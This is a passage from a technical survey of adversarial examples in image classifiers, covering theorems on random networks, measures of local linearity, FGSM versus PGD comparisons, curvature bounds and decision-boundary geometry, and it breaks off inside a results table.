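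Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position, which leaves less randomness to average over. Daniely proved in 2025 that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but at a greater distance than in the other theorems and without a way to find them. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed that one gradient step of constant length finds an adversarial example with probability at least 95%. They separate the input into spatial frequencies, which a convolution treats independently, and bound how much each layer can magnify them. Their theorem covers smooth versions of ReLU, and they conjecture that it extends to ReLU itself.

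| Theorem | Activation | Hidden layers | Width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | Any fixed number | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the last | Many tiny steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues, first theorem | Smooth | One | Less than exponential in n | One step |
| Bubeck and colleagues, second theorem | ReLU | One | From about n log² n to about exp(n^0.24) | One step |
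| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | Any fixed number | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | Almost any | One or more | Any width that grows with n | One step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Smooth | Any fixed number, convolutional | Channels must not increase much between layers | One step |

All six theorems measure perturbations in the Euclidean norm.

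### Gradient size and image size

The √n law Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for networks at initialisation also covers the max norm. The slope of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU unit on it is on. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. Dividing by the number of inputs offsets the number of paths, and the factor of 2 offsets the half of the units that are off.

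The typical Euclidean length of the gradient therefore does not depend on the number of layers, their arrangement or the size of the image. A gradient of fixed length spread over n pixels has slopes of about 1/√n each, and their absolute values sum to about √n. Changing each pixel by at most ε can thus produce a first-order rise in the loss proportional to ε√n. The Euclidean norm gives the same scaling, because a perturbation that changes each pixel by ε has length ε√n. Starting with smaller weights would not solve the problem, because multiplying all the weights of such a network by the same positive constant leaves its decisions unchanged.

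But the size of the gradient at a point does not determine whether an adversarial example exists nearby. Under this initialisation, the average squared gradient is the same at every depth, yet the very deep networks of Bartlett and colleagues compute almost constant functions.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 0.08% of the pixel range. This is a fifth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, small enough that a linear approximation should be very accurate. They also tested networks on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, which they shrank from 256 by 256 pixels instead of enlarging small images. Vulnerability again grew with image size, so the pixels copied during enlargement cannot be the whole explanation.

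In trained networks, the gap between gradient sizes on test and training images also grew like √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that networks may return to the gradient behaviour they had at initialisation on inputs away from the training images. This would explain why a theorem about random weights predicts measurements on trained networks.

### What survives training

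All the theorems above depend on random weights and allow almost any input. Random weights keep the gradient steady and keep the output small relative to the product of the gradient's and input's lengths. For a ReLU network without bias terms, f(x) equals the dot product of its gradient and x, so the linear estimate of the distance to a sign change, as a fraction of the length of x, is the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient. With random weights, this cosine is about 1/√n. Training can make it much larger by aligning the weights with whatever separates the classes, as in Tanay and Griffin's robust linear classifier.

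Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. In a small test on MNIST, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to length 28 and found adversarial examples a few units away for most of the 1,000 images they tried. Their attack took repeated gradient steps, so the result supports the predicted distance but doesn't show that the networks are nearly linear.

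*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves a result about trained weights, but only for inputs of length √n that are nearly at right angles to one another. The result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on N such inputs by gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps. By earlier theorems, once such a network fits its training data, further training moves the direction of its weights towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of a constrained problem: minimize the sum of squared weights while keeping every training output at least 1 on the correct side of zero. This point may not be the best solution. Vardi and colleagues proved that the network is vulnerable at every such point, even though robust networks exist.

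Consider N = 1,000 training inputs, all exactly at right angles to one another, in n = 3,072 dimensions. A robust network can use one hidden unit per input, each inactive on all the other inputs, and no perturbation shorter than √n/4, or about 13.9, changes its decision on any of them. Half the sum of its squared weights is about 1,000. Two ReLU units can instead compute a linear function that fits all 1,000 inputs and reduces that quantity to about 1.1, but its boundary is only √(n/N), or about 1.75, from each input. The theorem gives adversarial perturbations of the same order for every network that training can converge to when the classes are balanced. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued only that ordinary training does not favour robust functions, but in this setting it favours a fragile network over a robust one.

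The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of one class's training inputs minus the sum of the other's. With its sign reversed for the second class, it fools the network on every training input. The theorem proves that adversarial examples exist, but it does not show that the trained network is locally linear, because the perturbation is not the gradient at any particular input and the theorem does not limit how much the gradient changes direction between the original input and the perturbed one.

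The main theorem makes a severe assumption about the data. Even if the inputs are exactly orthogonal, it allows at most 1,024 of them in 3,072 dimensions, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images that are far from orthogonal. A second version allows any number of inputs if only a few have outputs exactly at the margin of 1. In experiments with far more training inputs than dimensions, the same perturbation still changed almost all the predicted labels.

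The theorem also covers only training inputs, while most work on robustness concerns new ones. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended it to test inputs and to training sets of any size, for data in well-separated Gaussian clusters. They proved that the trained network classifies new inputs accurately but is vulnerable to perturbations much shorter than √n, even though a robust network exists. Their result requires the cluster centres, rather than the training inputs, to be nearly at right angles, and it limits the number of clusters. In 3,072 dimensions, with centres exactly at right angles and points at a distance of about 1 from their centre, it allows at most nine clusters.

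## How linear trained networks are around an input

Theorems about networks with random weights don't establish how linear trained networks are, so researchers have measured it. Their results seem to conflict. One pair of researchers reported falsifying the linear explanation, while others found networks whose loss is almost linear across the whole perturbation budget. Much of the conflict arises because the studies used measures that respond to different departures from linearity.

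### Measures of linearity

The most direct measure is the error of the first-order approximation, or tangent plane, at a perturbed image:

|L(x + d) − L(x) − g·d|

The error of the linear approximation depends on which perturbation d one picks. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, avoided this choice by taking the largest error within the budget, which they called γ (gamma). No perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than |g·d| + γ. Finding the true maximum in a deep network is impractical, so they searched for it with 50 steps of PGD. The true γ may be larger than the value this search finds, and the gap is probably largest on jagged loss surfaces, which are the hardest to search.

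Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, used gradient alignment instead. They took the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the max-norm cube around it, and averaged over images and points. The result is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the gradients are nearly at right angles. This measure ignores changes in the gradient's length and uses random points rather than the ones an attacker would choose.

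For ReLU networks, one can also count the linear regions that a line from the image crosses per unit of distance. This count gives a kink that barely changes the slope the same weight as one that reverses it.

The gap between FGSM and PGD is an indirect measure of linearity. If the gradient is constant within the budget, FGSM finds the best perturbation and PGD cannot improve on it. A large gap is therefore evidence of curvature, but a small gap can also mean that both attacks failed.

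Two small cases show how much these measures can differ. One is the earlier two-pixel loss at ε = 0.5, where FGSM picks a poor corner. The other is logistic regression, for which FGSM is always optimal. Suppose the model's score margin for the correct label is 5, so the loss is ln(1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.007. Suppose also that the budget lets the attacker change the score by up to 10.

| Measure | Two-pixel loss | Logistic regression |
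|---|---|---|
| Linear forecast of the rise under FGSM | 0.60 | 0.067 |
| True rise under FGSM | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| Largest possible rise | 0.90 | 5.0 |
| γ | 0.50 | 4.93 |
| Gradient alignment with random points (average) | 0.80 | 1 |
| Gradient alignment with the FGSM corner | −0.2 | 1 |

Logistic regression is about ten times less linear than the two-pixel loss when measured by γ, although its score is exactly linear and one step finds the best perturbation. This is because cross-entropy is almost flat while the classifier is confident and correct, and steep once it is wrong, so a linear forecast of the loss made at a confidently classified image is far too low. Gradient alignment has the opposite problem in the two-pixel case, where it makes the loss look more linear than it is. Its average is 0.80, but the alignment with the corner that FGSM picks is negative.

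Measuring the network's score before softmax avoids the first problem. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) does this by tracking the correct label's score along the FGSM direction and summing the squared differences from a straight line. This isolates the network's own curvature, but only in one direction.

### Counting linear regions

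Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an exact method for finding every linear region of a ReLU network that the line between two inputs crosses. A matrix multiplication keeps a straight line straight, so it adds no kinks. A ReLU layer adds one wherever the input to a unit passes through zero. If that input is q at one end of the line and r at the other, it reaches zero at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along, provided this is between 0 and 1. The algorithm cuts the line at all such points and passes each straight piece to the next layer, which may cut it again.

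Their example is a network with two ReLU units that scores loan applicants by age and income. Suppose an applicant moves in a straight line from age 20 and an income of $30,000 to age 30 and an income of $50,000. The input to the first unit goes from −1 to 2, crossing zero a third of the way along, and the input to the second goes from 4 to −2, crossing zero two thirds of the way along. The score plotted along this line therefore has three straight pieces, with kinks at ages 23.3 and 26.7.

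The exact calculation is feasible because it is restricted to a line. With l ReLU layers of k units each, the number of linear pieces grows at most like kˡ, whereas an earlier exact method that covered whole regions of input space took time exponential in k. In practice, most units stay on or off along the whole line, and the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

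Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to FGSM examples that the network misclassified, and to copies with random perturbations of the same size. For each line, they calculated the number of linear pieces per unit length. In one CIFAR-10 example, this was 212.60 along the FGSM direction, which changed the network's prediction from bird to cat, and 129.46 along a random direction, which left it at bird.

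The next table shows the median ratio of FGSM density to random density, with the interquartile range in brackets. DiffAI is a method for training provably robust networks.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |

FGSM lines thus usually cross more regions than random ones, and they do so much more consistently on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10 the excess is about as large in networks trained to resist attacks as in ordinary ones, so it can't be what makes ordinary networks vulnerable.

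The total number of regions varies with the training method. On CIFAR-10, FGSM lines typically crossed 3.37 times as many regions in the ordinary network as in the DiffAI network, and 1.48 times as many as in the PGD-trained one. On MNIST, the ratio was 3.05 for DiffAI but only 0.88 for PGD, so the lines crossed more regions in the PGD-trained network than in the ordinary one. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear, but their MNIST result for PGD shows the opposite. They left open whether having fewer regions makes a network robust, robustness reduces the number of regions, or some third factor affects both.

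### What the region counts refute

Sotoudeh and Thakur took the linear explanation to assume that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region, and their counts refute that assumption. But the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues needed the network to be only approximately linear. They applied it to sigmoid networks and to LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, which have smoothly curved units and no linear regions of this kind.

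A network can be approximately linear along a line even if the line crosses many of its linear regions. By the previous section's estimates for a CIFAR-10-sized input, a step of length 1 in a random network with 10,000 hidden ReLU units crosses about 60 kinks but changes the gradient by only about 11% of the gradient's length.

In another experiment in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur averaged the gradients of trained networks along the line from a black image to each CIFAR-10 test image, a common way to find which pixels influenced a prediction. In the largest of three networks, these lines crossed about 14,000 regions on average, but about 220 evenly spaced gradients were typically enough to get within 5% of the exact answer, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. This also suggests that neighbouring regions often have similar gradients, although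 an average can be accurate even when the individual gradients fluctuate.

The higher count along FGSM directions is roughly what one would expect from the linear argument. A perturbation aligned with the weights changes the inputs to hidden units more than random noise of the same size does, so more of those inputs are likely to pass through zero.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that their first test was stricter than necessary, because FGSM needs only a reasonably constant gradient. They therefore compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in each region along the line to the adversarial example, weighting each region by its share of the line. The average deviation was above 250%.

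This result bears on approximate linearity, but what it implies depends on whether the gradient changed in length, direction or both. If the deviation is measured relative to the length of the original gradient, two gradients of equal length can differ by at most 200%, when they point in opposite directions. An average above 250% would therefore mean that the gradients along the line were, on average, more than 1.5 times as long as the one at the image. The average alone doesn't show whether their direction also changed.

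Cross-entropy can lengthen the gradient even if the network is linear. In the logistic regression example, the gradient of the loss keeps the same direction but is about 150 times as long at the end of the FGSM step as at the start, and its average deviation along the line is about 7,400%. Sotoudeh and Thakur described the gradient at the image as the one FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss, so this effect could account for some or all of their 250% figure. If they instead compared gradients of the network's scores, softmax did not affect the result, and the figure would be strong evidence against approximate linearity.

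On either reading, the tangent plane at the image poorly predicts how much the loss rises. It is easier to judge from how well the attacks work whether the plane also poorly predicts which directions raise the loss.

### One step against many

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a large gap between FGSM and PGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, an 18-layer residual network called ResNet-18. They then trained it for 20 more passes through the training set on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. After this training, they repeated the attacks at the same budget of 4/255.

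| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

In the ordinary network, nearly all of the images on which FGSM failed still had an adversarial example within the budget. In the fine-tuned network, FGSM produced about 90% as many errors as PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called it somewhat paradoxical that the fine-tuned network is more robust but also "easier to fool", in the sense that a simple attack does almost as well as a complex one.

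FGSM can fall short because it moves some pixels the wrong way or because it moves too far. Both happen in the two-pixel example. Along the line to the FGSM corner, the increase in loss peaks at 0.18 when each pixel has moved by 0.3, then falls to 0.1 at the corner. A shorter step would almost double the increase, but moving to a different corner would raise the loss by 0.9.

The gap also depends on the strength of the stronger attack. Qin and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.76% under a 20-step gradient-sign attack, but 48.79% under an attack that targeted each wrong class in turn and succeeded if any attempt worked. They suggested that some gradient masking may remain even after standard adversarial training, meaning that the local gradient does not point towards nearby adversarial examples. The 56.9% in the table may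 therefore overstate the fine-tuned network's robustness, and a very small gap between FGSM and PGD does not prove that the loss is linear.

Other measures do support the finding that successful adversarial training makes the loss more linear. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples at a budget of 8/255, varying the number of steps. γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. Because cross-entropy is a logarithm, an error of 0.1 in the forecast corresponds to misjudging the probability of the correct label by about 10%, and an error of 10 to misjudging it by a factor of about 22,000. The networks with the large γ had zero accuracy under the strongest attack, while the others had about 46%.

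Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the loss of a ResNet-18 during training on FGSM examples at the same budget. Until the network abruptly lost its linearity, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM.

These results fit poorly with one part of the 2014 argument, in which Goodfellow and colleagues saw a "fundamental tension" between models that are easy to train because they are linear and models that use non-linear effects to resist attacks. In these experiments, the networks that best resist attack generally have a more linear loss within the budget than ordinary networks do. A network with a linear loss can still be robust if the slope is gentle, because the loss then rises only a little.

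### A useful direction and a poor forecast

The input gradient gives an attacker a useful direction in ordinary networks. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. One step at 4/255 lowers this to 38.0%, so it causes errors on most of the images the network had classified correctly. The direction doesn't have to be exact. Goodfellow and colleagues also reliably produced adversarial examples by rotating the image vector through a small angle towards the gradient, which is a different perturbation from FGSM's.

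PGD succeeds on some images where FGSM fails, which shows that the gradient often does not give the best direction. The linear estimate of how much the loss will rise is even less reliable. Softmax makes it too low at confidently classified images, and kinks can make it too high. These errors can partly cancel, so even an accurate estimate at a single point is weak evidence that the loss is linear between the input and that point.

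The 2026 monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* still calls the first-order calculation "the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are not merely numerical accidents". The measurements support it as an explanation of how small changes can add up to an error, but not as a description of the loss across the whole perturbation budget. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists local linearity as one of several explanations, along with the geometry of decision boundaries and large singular values in the weight matrices.

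The measurements above come from convolutional and residual networks on small images, and they may not hold for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights (the weight Hessian) in each block of the transformers in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found large differences between blocks. This kind of curvature doesn't show how linear the loss is around an image.

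## What curvature reveals about the distance to an error

The linear estimate of the distance from an image to an error divides the rise in loss that an error requires by the slope of the loss at the image. Curvature changes the distance. If the slope steepens away from the image, the error is closer than the linear estimate. In their 2018 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the size of this change for a loss that is exactly quadratic around the image.

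### Bounds for a quadratic loss

The theorem applies to a two-class classifier that makes an error once the loss reaches a threshold t. With cross-entropy, t is ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss when the correct class has a probability of one half. The margin c = t − L(x) is how much the attacker must raise the loss. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, ν (nu), is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most, and u is the unit vector in that direction. The theorem also assumes that ν is not negative.

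A perturbation of Euclidean length a adds at most ‖g‖a through the slope and at most ½νa² through the curvature. It cannot cause an error unless

‖g‖a + ½νa² ≥ c

Solving for a gives a lower bound on the length of the shortest fooling perturbation, r*:

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The length of any perturbation that raises the loss by c is an upper bound on the length of r*. A step of length a along u, or along −u if g·u is negative, raises the loss by exactly |g·u|a + ½νa². Setting this equal to c and solving for a gives the same formula with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖.

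The table shows the bounds for a gradient of length 1 and c = 1, in arbitrary units of loss. The upper bound also depends on the cosine between the gradient and u. The two values, 0.43 and 0.90, are averages that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on real networks. The row for ν = 0 uses the limits of the formulas, c/‖g‖ and c/|g·u|.

| ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, cosine 0.43 | Upper bound, cosine 0.90 |
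|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along u, because a single step then benefits fully from both the slope and the curvature. They also converge as ν grows, whatever the angle, since both approach √(2c/ν). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, but in this example it is negative for any ν above 0.5, so it is uninformative for the last three rows.

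### What the quadratic assumption leaves out

The lower bound holds only if the loss stays quadratic all the way to the error. It fails in the earlier logistic regression example, where the score margin is 5. If the weight vector has length 1, the true distance to an error is exactly 5, but the linear estimate c/‖g‖ is about 103. Including the curvature at the image reduces the estimate to 13.4, which is still more than twice the true distance and so is not a lower bound. The estimate is too large because the curvature at the decision boundary is about 38 times that at the image, and a Hessian computed at the image doesn't capture this increase.

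Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound without the quadratic assumption. They replaced the loss with f, the difference between the scores of the predicted class and the other class, and the curvature at the image with K, the largest curvature of f anywhere within a distance R. In the Euclidean case, every fooling perturbation d satisfies

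‖d‖ ≥ min(R, f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ½RK))

for every choice of R, so one can pick the R that gives the best bound. If K is the same at all distances, the best R gives the formula of the quadratic bound again, with f(x) and K in place of c and ν. For logistic regression K is zero, and the bound is exactly 5.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice. Finding K means searching the whole ball for the point of greatest curvature, and the proof requires twice-differentiable scores, which excludes ReLU networks. When Mustafa and colleagues turned the bound into a training penalty, they used the curvature at the image instead of K, which brings back the quadratic assumption.

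Both results are for two classes, though Mustafa and colleagues extend theirs to more by taking the smallest bound over the wrong classes. The quadratic bounds are on Euclidean distance. Converting them to the max norm divides the lower bound by √n and leaves the upper bound unchanged, so on CIFAR-10 the ratio of the upper bound to the lower grows by a factor of about 55.

### Few directions with large curvature

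Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used gradient differences over a finite distance and averaged the sorted eigenvalues over 100 test images. Before adversarial fine-tuning, a few eigenvalues were large and nearly all the rest were close to zero. Fine-tuning made the large ones much smaller.

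With a spectrum like this, the loss curves very little along a typical random direction. If ten eigenvalues were 24 and the other 3,062 were zero, the average curvature along a random direction would be about 0.08. An attacker who moved in the direction of greatest curvature would encounter about 300 times as much. This is one reason gradient alignment with random points can overstate how linear a loss is.

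The gradient does tend to point along directions of high curvature. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine between the gradient and u averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that their bounds are approximately tight in practice. This is clearly true of the fine-tuned network. In the ordinary network, how tight they are depends on the curvature. At a cosine of 0.43, the upper bound can be up to 2.3 times the lower one when ν is small, but is only about 8% higher at ν = 24 in the example above.

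The cosine's rise from 0.43 to 0.90 may reflect a change in the source of the curvature. Softmax bends a confident network's loss almost entirely along the gradient, while kinks can bend it in any direction. If fine-tuning mostly removed the kinks' contribution, we would expect a cosine close to 1, although nobody seems to have tested this.

A comparison before and after fine-tuning can't show that the lower curvature caused the greater robustness, since fine-tuning may also change the slope and the margin. Penalising curvature directly during training is a better test.

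### Steep slopes and bending slopes

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, yet adversarial training makes networks both more linear and more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their own result "somewhat surprising" for this reason. The quadratic bound resolves the contradiction because it depends separately on slope and curvature, so either a steep slope or high curvature can put an error close to the image.

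The next table gives the distance to an error for c = 1 when the gradient points along u, which makes the bounds exact.

| Slope ‖g‖ | Curvature ν | Distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The top row is the case Goodfellow and colleagues described, a perfectly straight loss with a steep slope. Halving the slope doubles the distance to an error. In the third row the slope starts only a quarter as steep, but the error is just as close because the slope increases along the way. Halving the initial slope barely increases the distance in this case, while removing the curvature quadruples it.

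At ν = 24, the distance to an error never exceeds √(2c/ν), or about 0.29, however small the slope is at the image. A training method that flattens the loss only at the image itself can therefore leave an error nearby and hide it from attacks that start by following the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

Whether the gradient or the curvature matters more depends on the perturbation's length. In the direction of u, the curved term exceeds the linear one beyond a length of 2‖g‖/ν, which is 0.08 in the third row. This fits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that gradient size predicts vulnerability at very small budgets. It also fits the gap between FGSM and PGD at larger budgets.

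The 2014 argument also concerned a different kind of non-linearity, in which the loss bends downwards along the gradient. If the loss has slope 1 and curvature −κ (kappa) in that direction, moving a distance a raises it by a − ½κa². This rise peaks at 1/(2κ), so if κ is more than 0.5 the loss never reaches c = 1 on that line. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that strongly non-linear models such as RBF networks would provide this kind of protection. The eigenvalue ν measures upward bending, which only helps the attacker. A network can therefore have strong upward curvature and still lack the downward curvature that would protect it.

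### The shape of the decision boundary

The loss depends on how confident the network is, but whether the network makes an error depends only on which score is highest. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the loss and its curvature but does not move the decision boundaries. Some researchers have therefore studied the curvature of the boundary itself.

Let F(z) be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so that the boundary between the two classes is the set of points where F is zero. At a point z on the boundary, the gradient ∇F(z) is at right angles to it. A plane that contains this gradient and a direction v along the boundary cuts the boundary in a curve, whose curvature is

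κ(z, v) = vᵀH_F v / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖)

where H_F is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The radius of the circle that fits the curve best at z is 1/|κ|. With this choice of F, positive curvature means that the boundary curls round the image, and negative curvature means that it bends away. An n-pixel image has n − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the boundary.

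In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at angles, so it curves only where the pieces meet.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the principal curvatures of two CIFAR-10 networks' decision boundaries at the points closest to 1,000 images. The great majority were close to zero. Of the rest, more were negative than positive, so the boundary curves away from a typical image more than it curves around it. The signs reverse when curvature is measured from an adversarial example just across the boundary, and Fawzi and colleagues used this to detect perturbed images.

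The curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues extracted common directions from 100 training images, and the boundary was also strongly curved along these directions near other images. The most curved directions looked like small striped patches. The first 200 span 6.5% of the input dimensions. Noise within that subspace changed the network's labels much more often than noise of the same length outside it.

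The table shows what fraction of the length of several kinds of vector remains after projection onto this subspace.

| Vector | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Squaring these numbers gives the share of each vector's squared length that is in the subspace. The share is about 40% for an adversarial perturbation, compared with about 6% for random noise and 1% for the difference between two images. The curved directions are therefore ones in which real images vary little, as in Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries. But about 60% of the perturbation's squared length is outside the subspace, so an attacker also uses other directions.

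Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues argue in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) that several earlier papers used faulty curvature formulas. One fault is that the matrix Fawzi and colleagues use to remove the component along the gradient works only if the gradient has length 1. The formula above for a single direction along the boundary does not have this problem.

Paiton and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one adversarially, using smooth units to avoid kinks. They measured curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 images and found both positive and negative curvature at every point. The normally trained network's average curvature near images tended to be negative, which agrees with the 2017 result, and adversarial training made the boundary flatter. The training method affected curvature more than the architecture did.

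They also looked for mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. A perturbation of length 0.25 in the closest direction reduced the normally trained network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%, and in the tenth direction accuracy still fell to 10.48%. The adversarially trained network kept 79.93% accuracy in the closest direction and lost none in the tenth. Errors this close in so many directions are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. Fawzi and colleagues' experiments with an ImageNet network also count against this idea. When an ordinary image and an adversarial example had the same predicted label, they always found a path between them that stayed inside that label's region.

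In theory, boundaries can be much more strongly curved than these. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that a boundary's curvature at the input can grow exponentially with depth in random networks. This is consistent with the proofs that random networks are nearly linear around an input, because those proofs keep the depth fixed while the layers get wider.

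### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes the predicted label of most images when added to them. Such vectors are more puzzling than ordinary adversarial examples, for which the attacker can choose a new direction for each image. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) explains why they exist by comparing flat decision boundaries with curved ones.

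Suppose every image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, and the shortest paths to the boundary all lie in a subspace of m dimensions. A random vector in that subspace has about 1/√m of its length along any one of these paths, so it must be about √m long to cross the boundary. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is 9 and the length is about 3, whereas random noise in all 3,072 dimensions would need to be about 55 long. The vector points away from the boundary for about half of the images, so the theorem guarantees only that either adding or subtracting it will work. In deep networks, the shortest paths span many more dimensions than there are classes, and the flat model then predicts longer universal perturbations than researchers have found.

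If the decision boundary curves around an image, a sideways step can reach it. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius R and the image is inside it, at distance 1 from the boundary. A step at right angles to the shortest path reaches the boundary after a distance of √(2R − 1), which is 3 for R = 5. If the boundary were flat, a step in that direction would never reach it. Because the circle is symmetrical, a step in the opposite direction works too. If the boundary curves around most images in the same direction, one step in that direction makes the classifier mislabel most of them.

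The 2017 theorem quantifies this for an m-dimensional subspace in which the boundary has curvature of at least κ near almost every image. A random vector of length roughly 1/√κ + 1/(κ√m) from this subspace then fools the classifier on most images. The first term is the sideways step, and the second allows for random vectors that lean slightly away from the boundary. The subspace doesn't have to include every curved direction, so the theorem can apply even though most of them bend away from the image.

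Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that large curvature causes the vulnerability to universal perturbations, but this conclusion doesn't extend to ordinary adversarial examples. A boundary point can be the closest to an image only if the boundary's radius of curvature there is at least the distance to the image. In the example, R is therefore at least 1, so the sideways step is never shorter than the direct one. Curvature explains why different images can share a perturbation, but an image close to the boundary is vulnerable even if the boundary is completely flat.

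Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tested how moving images along the shared directions affects their classification. For each class, they averaged the second derivatives of the score difference over many boundary points and extracted the most curved directions. Moving an image either way along a positively curved direction pushed it into the class. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern made a network classify a deer as a frog and had a similar effect on other images. Moving images along negatively curved directions pushed them out of the class, and moving them along flat directions hardly changed the scores.

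Jetley and colleagues then kept only the components of the test images that lay in selected directions. A fairly small number of the most curved directions often preserved most of the network's accuracy, and the flattest directions contributed the least. Attacks confined to a subspace needed large perturbations unless the subspace contained directions the network used to classify images. They concluded that accuracy and vulnerability come from the same directions, so a defence that discards those directions must also lose accuracy.

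They illustrated this with AlexNet by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 200 pixels per side and enlarging them again. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 55.80%, while the success rate of perturbations computed for the original network fell from 100% to 32.75%. The resizing gave little protection against perturbations five times as long, which succeeded 94.35% of the time and were still only about 1% of the length of the image.

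These experiments don't show that curvature itself is responsible. Jetley and colleagues got the same pattern of accuracy when they chose directions from first-order perturbations, without using second derivatives. The directions in which these networks' boundaries bend are largely the ones in which their scores are steep, so removing or adding components along them changes both curvature and slope.

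### Curvature from labels alone

All these measurements require the network's derivatives. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimates boundary curvature using only the labels that a classifier returns. The method builds on an attack that moves from one boundary point to another, each closer to the original image than the last. Two successive points and the original image define a plane, and Sun assumes that the boundary between the points is a circular arc in that plane.

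Many circles pass through two given points, and each has one point closest to the original image. These closest points form a curve, and the method uses binary search along it to find where the label changes. That location identifies the circle, and the inverse of its radius is the estimated curvature, with length measured in units of the current distance between the image and the boundary.

The table gives the average logarithm of the estimate for several classifiers, at distances of 1 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and 30 to 40 on ImageNet. The robust CIFAR-10 networks are designed to resist Euclidean perturbations.

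| Data | Training | Accuracy under attack | Average log curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | −0.63 |
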